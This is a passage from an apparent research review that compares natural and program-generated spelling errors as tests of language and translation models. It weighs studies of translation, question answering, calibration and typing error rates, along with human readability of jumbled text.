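Natural errors did the least damage in every row, but the comparison isn't fair because they changed fewer words. Only 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech had an entry on the list of natural errors, and the rest stayed intact. The keyboard program altered nearly every word.

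Adjusting roughly for the share of words damaged removes much of the difference between natural errors and swaps. For charCNN in German, natural errors damage 40% of the words and lower the score by 20.8 points, or about half a point for each percent of words damaged. Swaps, which affect only words of four letters or more, lower it by 25.5 points. The two would be equally harmful per damaged word if 49% of the words were that long, which is plausible for spoken German. The same adjustment doesn't work for keyboard typos, because a score that has fallen to 6 points can't fall much further.

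The natural errors also affected different words than the swaps did. The German list contains only 1,344 words but covers 40% of the text, so many of them must be very common. Its coverage drops to 25% among words longer than four characters. Swaps never change the shortest words. Even if both methods had damaged the same number of words, the swaps would have damaged more of the words that carry the meaning.

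Belinkov and Bisk also plotted the scores of char2char and Nematus against the percentage of German words modified, with separate curves for natural errors, swaps and shuffled letters. These curves are a much better basis for comparison than the table. Belinkov and Bisk conclude from them that even small amounts of noise cause substantial losses, but they don't discuss how the curves differ at equal percentages.

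On the Czech data, Nematus did best on natural errors, followed by char2char and charCNN, but the order was reversed on both swaps and keyboard typos. The gaps on natural errors were small, and the synthetic text was so damaged that no system translated it well. Still, choosing a system by its synthetic scores would have meant choosing the one that handled real misspellings worst.

### The mistakes people make

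Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand:

| Type of error | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling by sound | 34% | Trotzdem → Trozdem, sieht → zieht |
| Missing letter | 32% | erfahren → erfaren, Babysitter → Babysiter |
| Wrong word forms, swapped or extra letters, spelling variants and others | the rest | Eltern → Eltren |

With so few examples, each of the two large shares has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The sample does show that keyboard slips and swapped letters, which most typo generators imitate, were a minority. In the French collection, most corrections involved accents, wrong grammatical endings and homophones (words that sound the same but are spelled differently).

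The boundaries between these types are loose. "Trozdem" is a spelling by sound, but a program that deletes random letters would sometimes produce it too. "Zieht" ("pulls") is a correct German word, but the writer meant "sieht" ("sees"). A random edit can produce a real word only by chance, and many generators are designed to exclude real words.

Real misspellings change a model's vectors about as much as generated ones. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites a test by Benamar and colleagues of two French versions of BERT, using 100 misspelt words from each of three kinds of text. The average cosine similarity between the misspelt and correct forms was 0.39 for medical texts, 0.19 for legal texts and 0.27 for emails. Li and colleagues measured 0.29 for generated typos in English words that had their own token. The comparison is loose because the languages and models differ.

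### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

If synthetic and natural errors posed the same problem, a model that had learned to handle one kind should also handle the other. Belinkov and Bisk trained new systems on damaged text to test this. These are the scores of the French charCNN system:

| Training text | Tested on clean text | On keyboard typos | On natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
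| Clean | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Shuffled letters and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Shuffled letters, keyboard typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on keyboard typos nearly solved keyboard typos but didn't help with natural errors, and training on natural errors didn't help with keyboard typos. A simpler system, which represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, showed the same pattern. After training on keyboard typos, it scored 29.75 on new keyboard typos but 13.16 on natural errors, where a system trained on natural errors scored 27.49.

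The last comparison overstates the difference between natural errors and those made by a keyboard program. The natural errors in the training and test texts came from the same list, which has fewer than three misspellings per word. A system can therefore learn that "recieve" means "receive" by seeing it many times, without learning to read misspelt words in general. A keyboard program produces many more variants of each word, which are harder to memorise. To separate skill from memory, the researchers would have needed to keep some of the listed misspellings out of the training text.

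Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reported the opposite result on the same talks. They trained a transformer that also builds its word vectors from letters. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped letter. They then tested it on natural errors from the same collections, at several rates:

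| Language | Words misspelt in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
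| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest rate, synthetic noise in training recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. (The Czech rate tops out at 24.5% here and reached 51% in the earlier study, although the errors came from the same essays, so the Czech scores of the two studies aren't comparable.)

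Both results can be right because the training noise differed. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success mainly to deletions and insertions, which the earlier study did not include. To check this, they trained more German systems and tested them on text with 39.4% of the words misspelt. The score was 12.49 for the system trained without noise and 23.34 for the one trained with all four types.

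| Type of training noise | Score with only this type | Score with the other three types |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Where the two studies overlap, they mostly agree. A keyboard typo is a substitution, and substitutions alone didn't help in either study. Without deletions, three quarters of the improvement disappeared. This fits the hand-sorted German sample, in which a third of the errors were missing letters and several of the spellings by sound also lacked a letter. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions also help by changing the distances between the remaining letters, which forces the system to rely less on exact positions.

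The amount of noise may matter too. Belinkov and Bisk damaged nearly every eligible word and used one fixed noisy copy of the training text, while the later study left most words clean and drew new errors on every pass. Neither study varies these conditions separately, so their contribution is unknown.

The same training had no clear effect on comments from Reddit, where the score changed from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English. Those comments stand out for their slang, new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", rather than for frequent misspellings. Deleting a random letter does little to prepare a system for these features.

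*Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) compares random and realistic errors more directly. It describes a generator that imitates the error patterns in real search queries. A spelling corrector trained on the generator's output fixed 56.84% of real search typos, compared with 43.70% for one trained on uniformly random typos. The realistic generator had an advantage in this test because its patterns came from the same search data, although those patterns also transferred to other collections of misspellings.

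### Error rates from corrected writing

Collections of corrected writing contain whole texts with every correction marked, so they show how often people make each mistake, which lists of misspellings don't. KaziText, the noise generator introduced in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, takes its error rates from such collections. It divides errors into eight types: accents, capital letters, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common replacements such as "a" for "the". For each group of writers, it estimates how often each type occurs and stores the rates as a profile.

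The user chooses a profile and a target share of edited tokens, and KaziText scales all the probabilities by the same factor to reach that share. It also varies the error rate from sentence to sentence as much as the original writers did, so some sentences contain many errors and others none. Most other typo generators spread errors evenly across sentences.

The collections also show what a realistic severity is:

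| Writers | Tokens with a correction |
|---|---|
| Native English students | 4.7% |
| Native Czech students | 5.8% |
| Learners of English, three collections | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| Czech web discussions | 15.6% |
| Learners of German | 16.8% |
| Learners of Czech | 22.1% |

These figures include grammar and punctuation, so the rates for spelling alone are lower. A suite with 30% to 50% of its words misspelled therefore has far more spelling errors than native speakers make, even when they write carelessly.

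The researchers used the profiles to corrupt test sets for translation, reading comprehension, grammatical analysis and other tasks. Performance fell roughly linearly as the share of edited tokens rose to 30%. At the same error rate, profiles with different mixtures of errors lowered performance by similar amounts, and the researchers concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. If so, synthetic benchmarks would only need to get the error rate right.

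However, all these profiles come from real writers, and the comparison did not include random letter edits. The study's own results also include exceptions to the conclusion, because an error type can matter a great deal if a task depends on the feature it destroys. When the researchers put all text in lower case, systems that look for names lost more than 30 points of F1 in English and Czech but only 9 in German. German capitalises every noun, so a capital letter is weaker evidence that a word is a name.

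The KaziText paper also tests its method on fully natural errors. It assembles 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into an online translation service, each with a corrected version and an English translation. The two Czech versions differ only in the errors, which remain where the users made them.

| Translation system | BLEU on the sentences as typed | BLEU on the corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
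| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean text and KaziText noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points, and training on generated noise recovered 3.7 of those points with almost no loss on the corrected sentences. This is the best evidence that generated noise can prepare a model for real mistakes. It doesn't show whether the careful statistics were necessary, because the researchers did not train a comparison system on plain random typos.

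### The same questions, typed by people and by a program

Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, collected natural typing errors by asking three people to retype 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages without seeing what they had typed, so that they couldn't correct their mistakes. For the synthetic version, a program gave each word a 25% chance of a keyboard typo. F1 here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

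| | Generated typos | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Character error rate | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Average loss of F1, four models | 11.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Loss per percent of word errors | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Loss per percent of character errors | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The generated typos did more than four times as much damage, which Ravichander and colleagues attribute to the higher error rate. The last two rows, which are not in the paper, suggest that the rate explains most, but perhaps not all, of the difference. Generated typos are still about 1.4 times as harmful per damaged word and twice as harmful per damaged character. These ratios assume that losses grow in proportion to the error rate, and confirming them would require a generated version with a 7.4% word error rate.

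The typists could read the correct spelling while they worked, so the experiment captures typing slips but not errors made because someone doesn't know how to spell a word. A keyboard program should imitate such slips fairly well, but it would probably do worse at imitating the phonetic misspellings in the German collection.

Unlike the Czech translation systems, the four question-answering models kept the same order under both kinds of typo. BERT and RoBERTa were almost level on clean questions, with F1 scores of 84.7 and 84.4, but RoBERTa scored higher on generated typos (77.0 against 73.6) and on retyped questions (83.4 against 81.8). Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise can serve as a proxy for choosing a model when natural data are hard to collect. The Czech results suggest that this is safer at moderate error rates than when every word is damaged.

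Other comparisons also find that models handle real errors better than generated ones. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, simple text classifiers from 2007 did better on the real noise in emails, text messages and call-centre logs than on generated misspellings, apparently because people repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested large language models on typos from MulTypo, their keyboard-based generator, and on random edits that ignore the keyboard. Human raters mostly found MulTypo's typos more natural. The models handled these typos, and real typos from Wikipedia, better than the random edits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had met similar typos in their training data. If so, the most common human misspellings may hardly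 count as noise for these models, unlike random edits that nobody would type.

### What task scores imply for calibration

These studies measure task performance, and no published study seems to have compared calibration on natural and synthetic errors at the same severity. Task scores can still limit how much calibration could worsen. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE rises by its loss of accuracy minus its loss of confidence. ECE therefore can't rise by more than the loss of accuracy, as long as misspellings don't make the model more confident. In the question-answering experiment, BERT's exact-match accuracy fell by 3.6 points on retyped questions and by 11.0 points on generated typos. If both conditions held for BERT, its ECE could have risen by at most 0.036 with the real errors and 0.110 with the generated ones. A benchmark that sets its typo rate too high can therefore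 greatly exaggerate the calibration problem users would face.

Task scores don't measure how much confidence falls, which may well depend on the type of error. A typo such as "edning" produces an unusual sequence of tokens, which could make a model less certain. An error that is itself a real word, such as "zieht" for "sieht", may lead the model to understand a different sentence and answer with full confidence. Suppose that both kinds of error lower accuracy from 95% to 85%, and that an overconfident model's mean confidence falls from 96% to 88% with non-words but only to 95% with real words. Its ECE would be 0.03 with non-words and 0.10 with real words. A suite made of non-words would then underestimate the miscalibration, even at a perfectly matched error rate.

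How errors are distributed across questions also matters. Nearly half of the retyped questions had no errors, whereas a ten-word question in the synthetic version had only a 6% chance of having none. A temperature fitted on text with evenly spread errors would lower confidence on every question, including the many that real users type correctly.

*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, but it studied diffusion language models, an unusual type that fills in the hidden positions of a whole text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. It tested one such model, LLaDA 8B, on 400 school mathematics problems. With letter swaps at a severity of 0.15, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. ECE rose from 0.428 to 0.610, almost exactly as much as accuracy fell. Confidence also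 became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575.

With real human typos in 15.9% of the words, AUROC was 0.633, so the real typos seem to have done less harm, but this evidence is weak. The real typos left all numbers intact, which matters in mathematics problems. Accuracy with them was 76.5%, far above the 56.0% on clean text in the main experiment, so other conditions probably differed too. If both tests used 400 problems, 0.633 and 0.575 would differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. Yadav and colleagues give no ECE for the real typos.

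A proper test would need texts with real errors that someone later corrected, like the Czech sentences from the translation service, but for a task with clear right and wrong answers. A program could add as many synthetic errors to each corrected text as its writer had made, in words of similar length and importance. The evaluator would then compare accuracy, mean confidence and the Brier score on the corrected, natural and synthetic versions of the texts.

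## People's judgements of generated typos

Asking people whether generated typos look real is a simpler check than collecting real errors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did this for MulTypo, their keyboard-based generator.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

The user sets a typo rate. MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words, rounds to the nearest whole number, and adds that many typos one at a time. For each typo it picks a word, a position in the word and a type of edit.

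It picks word $w$, with $|w|$ letters, with probability

$$\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'}\sqrt{|w'|}}.$$

In MulTypo, a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. MulTypo skips one-letter words and numbers, including numbers written as words, such as "three". Once a word has a typo, MulTypo halves its selection weight, so a second typo in the same word is less likely.

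Typists rarely get the first letter wrong, so its weight is zero. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps in between. In "phone", the chances are 17% for the h, 22% for the o, 28% for the n and 33% for the e. The program then draws one of four edits:

| Edit | Probability | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | the next key to the left or right in the same row | phone → phine |
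| Deletion | 28.25% | one letter missing | phone → phoe |
| Swap | 28.25% | two neighbouring letters that belong to different hands | phone → phoen |
| Insertion | 15.25% | an extra letter from a neighbouring key | phone → phonme |

The swap rule is based on ten-finger typing, so it only swaps letters typed by different hands. It can turn "ending" into "edning", because the right hand types the n and the left hand types the d, but it can't turn "superb" into "supreb", because the left hand types both the e and the r. The keyboard rule also happens to prevent "not" from turning into "now" in one step, since W isn't next to T. It can still produce other real words, such as "firm" from "form".

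The typo rate is the number of typos per word, which is higher than the share of damaged words if some words get two typos. In a long text whose words are all the same length, typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% would damage about 10%, 36% and 57% of the words.

### The ratings

For each language, Liu and colleagues added typos to 30 sentences, 15 with MulTypo and 15 with a program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. Each set had five sentences at each of the three typo rates. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural.

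| Language | MulTypo sentences judged natural, of 15 | Layout-blind sentences judged natural, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

The difference was significant in every language except Arabic. The paper's text and table of ratings cover seven languages, but an appendix lists the fluency and average confidence of raters in twelve. People apparently also rated sentences in Armenian, Bengali, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil, but the paper doesn't give those ratings. The paper also reports a test in all twelve languages with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Gemini rated MulTypo's typos significantly more natural in every language except Arabic, but this is weak evidence of how people would rate them.

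The instructions to raters gave MulTypo an advantage. They defined natural typos as mistakes people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors influenced by adjacent keys as an example. MulTypo takes adjacent keys into account and the other program doesn't, so the ratings partly measure whether people can spot adjacent-key errors. The raters also saw no real typos, so although English raters rejected a third of the MulTypo sentences, it isn't clear whether they would have accepted many more sentences that a person had typed.

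In all seven languages, sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose. This limits what the ratings can show, because even when each typo is one that people make, people hardly ever make one in every second word. Raters can notice an odd typo, but they can't judge from fifteen sentences whether a generator makes each kind of error as often as typists do.

### What the kind of typo does to a severity curve

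Liu and colleagues also compared the two programs' typos with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, inserted into the same test sets. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi, on XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither) and MGSM (school mathematics).

| Source of typos | XNLI, 10% | XNLI, 40% | XNLI, 70% | MGSM, 10% | MGSM, 40% | MGSM, 70% |
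|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout-blind program | 56.25 | 48.83 | 40.67 | 46.90 | 26.00 | 12.00 |
| Wikipedia errors | 57.65 | 50.20 | 38.80 | 53.30 | 36.20 | 16.40 |
| MulTypo | 55.83 | 49.30 | 43.20 | 53.80 | 42.70 | 38.80 |

In mathematics, 70% MulTypo noise lowered scores less than 40% layout-blind noise, which edits letters at random. Linear interpolation between the layout-blind scores at 10% and 40% suggests that about 22% layout-blind noise would produce the same score as 70% MulTypo noise (38.80). On XNLI, the same method gives an equivalent of about 61%. A severity curve based on random letter edits can therefore greatly overstate how quickly scores fall with keyboard slips, and no single conversion factor corrects this for every task.

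Some of the gap in mathematics may instead come from changed numbers, which would make many problems unsolvable. MulTypo protects numbers, but Liu and colleagues describe the layout-blind program only as making the same edits without the keyboard constraints, so it is unclear whether that program protects them too.

A second comparison, in the paper's appendix, used Qwen3-4B on five tasks. The layout-blind typos did significantly more damage at all three rates in mathematics ($p$ of 0.002 or less) and reading comprehension ($p$ of 0.029 or less). In translation, the difference was significant only at the 70% rate. It was not significant on XNLI ($p$ of 0.62 to 0.77) or on MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU questions ($p$ of 0.13 to 0.17).

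The Wikipedia errors complicate the claim that models cope better with realistic typos. Liu and colleagues write that results with MulTypo generally lie between those with the other two sources. But in their table, which covers five tasks at three typo rates, models score highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 cases, and the MulTypo score lies in between in only two. Models score higher with the Wikipedia errors than with random edits, which ignore keyboard layout, in only eight cases. At the 70% rate, the Wikipedia errors lowered scores more than random edits did on every task except mathematics. Some of this damage isn't due to spelling, because the Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning. Even so, MulTypo may be too mild a substitute for real errors at high rates.

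### The same severity on different tasks

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 18 open-weight models at typo rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. They put typos into the test questions, including the answer options, but not into the instructions. These results are averages over languages and over the instruction-tuned models of a family:

| Models and task | Clean | Typo rate | Result with typos |
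|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, XNLI | – | 10% | almost unchanged |
| OLMo, XNLI | – | 70% | less than 10 points lower |
| Qwen, reading comprehension | just over 50 | 10% | about 45 |
| Gemma, mathematics | about 48 | 40% | about 33 |
| Qwen, mathematics | about 40 | 70% | about 27 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning far more than classification. This is usually true in points of accuracy, but a model can look robust on a classification task partly because its score has less room to fall. Guessing gets about 33% on the three-way XNLI task and close to 0% in mathematics, where the model has to write a number. When MulTypo noise rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma-3-4B's score fell by 12.6 points on XNLI and 15.0 in mathematics. It lost 56% of its advantage over guessing on XNLI, but only 28% in mathematics.

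The limit of 200 tokens per answer may also have affected the mathematics scores. Zhuo and colleagues found that models often repair a noisy question in writing before solving it, and a model that does so here could reach the limit before finishing its answer.

The effect of typos on scores also varies with language and model size. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's average score fell 17.5% from its clean value in Bengali and 5.6% in English, while Gemma's English score rose 2.0%. Averaged over all tasks and languages, the smallest Gemma model's score fell 9.9% and the largest's fell 3.7%.

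### Which severities occur in real typing

Typing studies usually report the share of wrong characters left in the finished text. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 1.17% for 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences. Nine in ten of them stayed below 2.66%. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports 2.3% for 37,370 people who typed on phones and other mobile devices.

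Benchmarks mostly report errors per word, so these character error rates need converting to word error rates. If errors occur independently in each character, a five-letter word contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-e)^5$, where $e$ is the character error rate. Real errors cluster a little, and in the retyped questions of Ravichander and colleagues, the word error rate was about four times the character error rate. The last column uses this ratio for the lower figure and the formula for the upper one.

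| Typists | Wrong characters | Damaged words, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Computer keyboard, average | 1.17% | 5–6% |
| Computer keyboard, nine in ten people stay below | 2.66% | 11–13% |
| Mobile devices, average | 2.3% | 9–11% |
| Blind smartphone users, with word prediction | 2.4% | 10–11% |
| Blind smartphone users, without word prediction | 3.2% | 13–15% |
| Typists who could not correct anything | 3.9% | 16–18% |

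The figures for blind users come from *Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards* (2024), and those in the last row come from *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), an experiment in which 65% of the sentences contained an error. The estimates could be too high for careful typists. *KeySense* (2026) measured word errors directly on a touchscreen, and its twelve participants left errors in only 0.85% of words with ordinary typing and 1.20% with a new ten-finger method.

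A benchmark level of 5% is close to the average typist's error rate at a computer, and 10% is close to the average on a phone. A level of 20% is slightly above what people produce when they can't correct anything, and 30%, 40% and 70% are far above the measured range. These are averages over many texts, but single short messages vary a lot. If 5.7% of words are wrong at random, about 11% of ten-word messages have at least two misspelled words, but only about 0.2% have four or more. A result at 20% therefore applies to a noticeable minority of short messages, and a result at 40% applies to almost none.

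In most of these studies people copied a correct text, so the error rates mainly count typing slips. Dhakal and colleagues recruited through a typing-test website, and 72% of their volunteers had taken a typing course. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the messages people send to chatbots. Corrected essays and web discussions have higher rates, but those rates include grammar and punctuation errors.

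The mix of errors matters as well as the rate. In a sample of 783 typists, Dhakal and colleagues found wrong letters in 1.65% of cases, missing letters in 0.80% and extra letters in 0.67%. MulTypo, by contrast, replaces and deletes letters equally often. The comparison is rough, because the sample includes errors that people later corrected and has no separate category for swaps. Still, it illustrates how a typo that looks natural to a rater may be too common or too rare in a benchmark.

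### How well people read damaged text

Whether the correct answer survives at 40% or 70% depends on whether a person can still read the question. A popular internet text once claimed that research at Cambridge had found jumbled words easy to read. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that no such research had taken place, and their own experiment found that jumbling has a cost. The blogger antmarakis, in *jumbled letters*, gives their reading speeds:

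| Position of the jumbled letters | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|
| none | 255 | – |
| middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| end | 189 | 26% |
| beginning | 163 | 36% |

People can read more slowly without understanding less. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* reports average comprehension of 96% among young and older adults, with no significant difference between normal sentences and those with swapped letters. Missing spaces seem to slow reading more than swapped letters do. In *Reading without spaces*, people read normal sentences aloud at 157 words per minute, sentences with swapped letters at 133, and sentences without spaces at 103.

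MulTypo doesn't change the first letter of a word, which should help human readers. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* cites earlier work in which swaps at the beginning of a word disrupted reading most. However, more than 70% of MulTypo's typos are not swaps, and according to antmarakis, replacing letters impairs reading much more than swapping them. At a typo rate of 70%, some words also have two or more typos, and *Nomen est omen*, a study of eye movements, notes that words are harder to understand the more jumbled and the less familiar they are.

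People can therefore probably follow most sentences at a 40% typo rate, and perhaps at 70%. However, comprehension questions in reading experiments may be easier than XNLI, where one misread word can change the relation between two sentences. Liu and colleagues' raters judged only how the typos looked, and no published study seems to have tested people on benchmark questions at these rates. A test with 100 questions per severity would be enough to find out whether people still answer most of them correctly. If they get about 90% right, it would measure their accuracy to within about six points.
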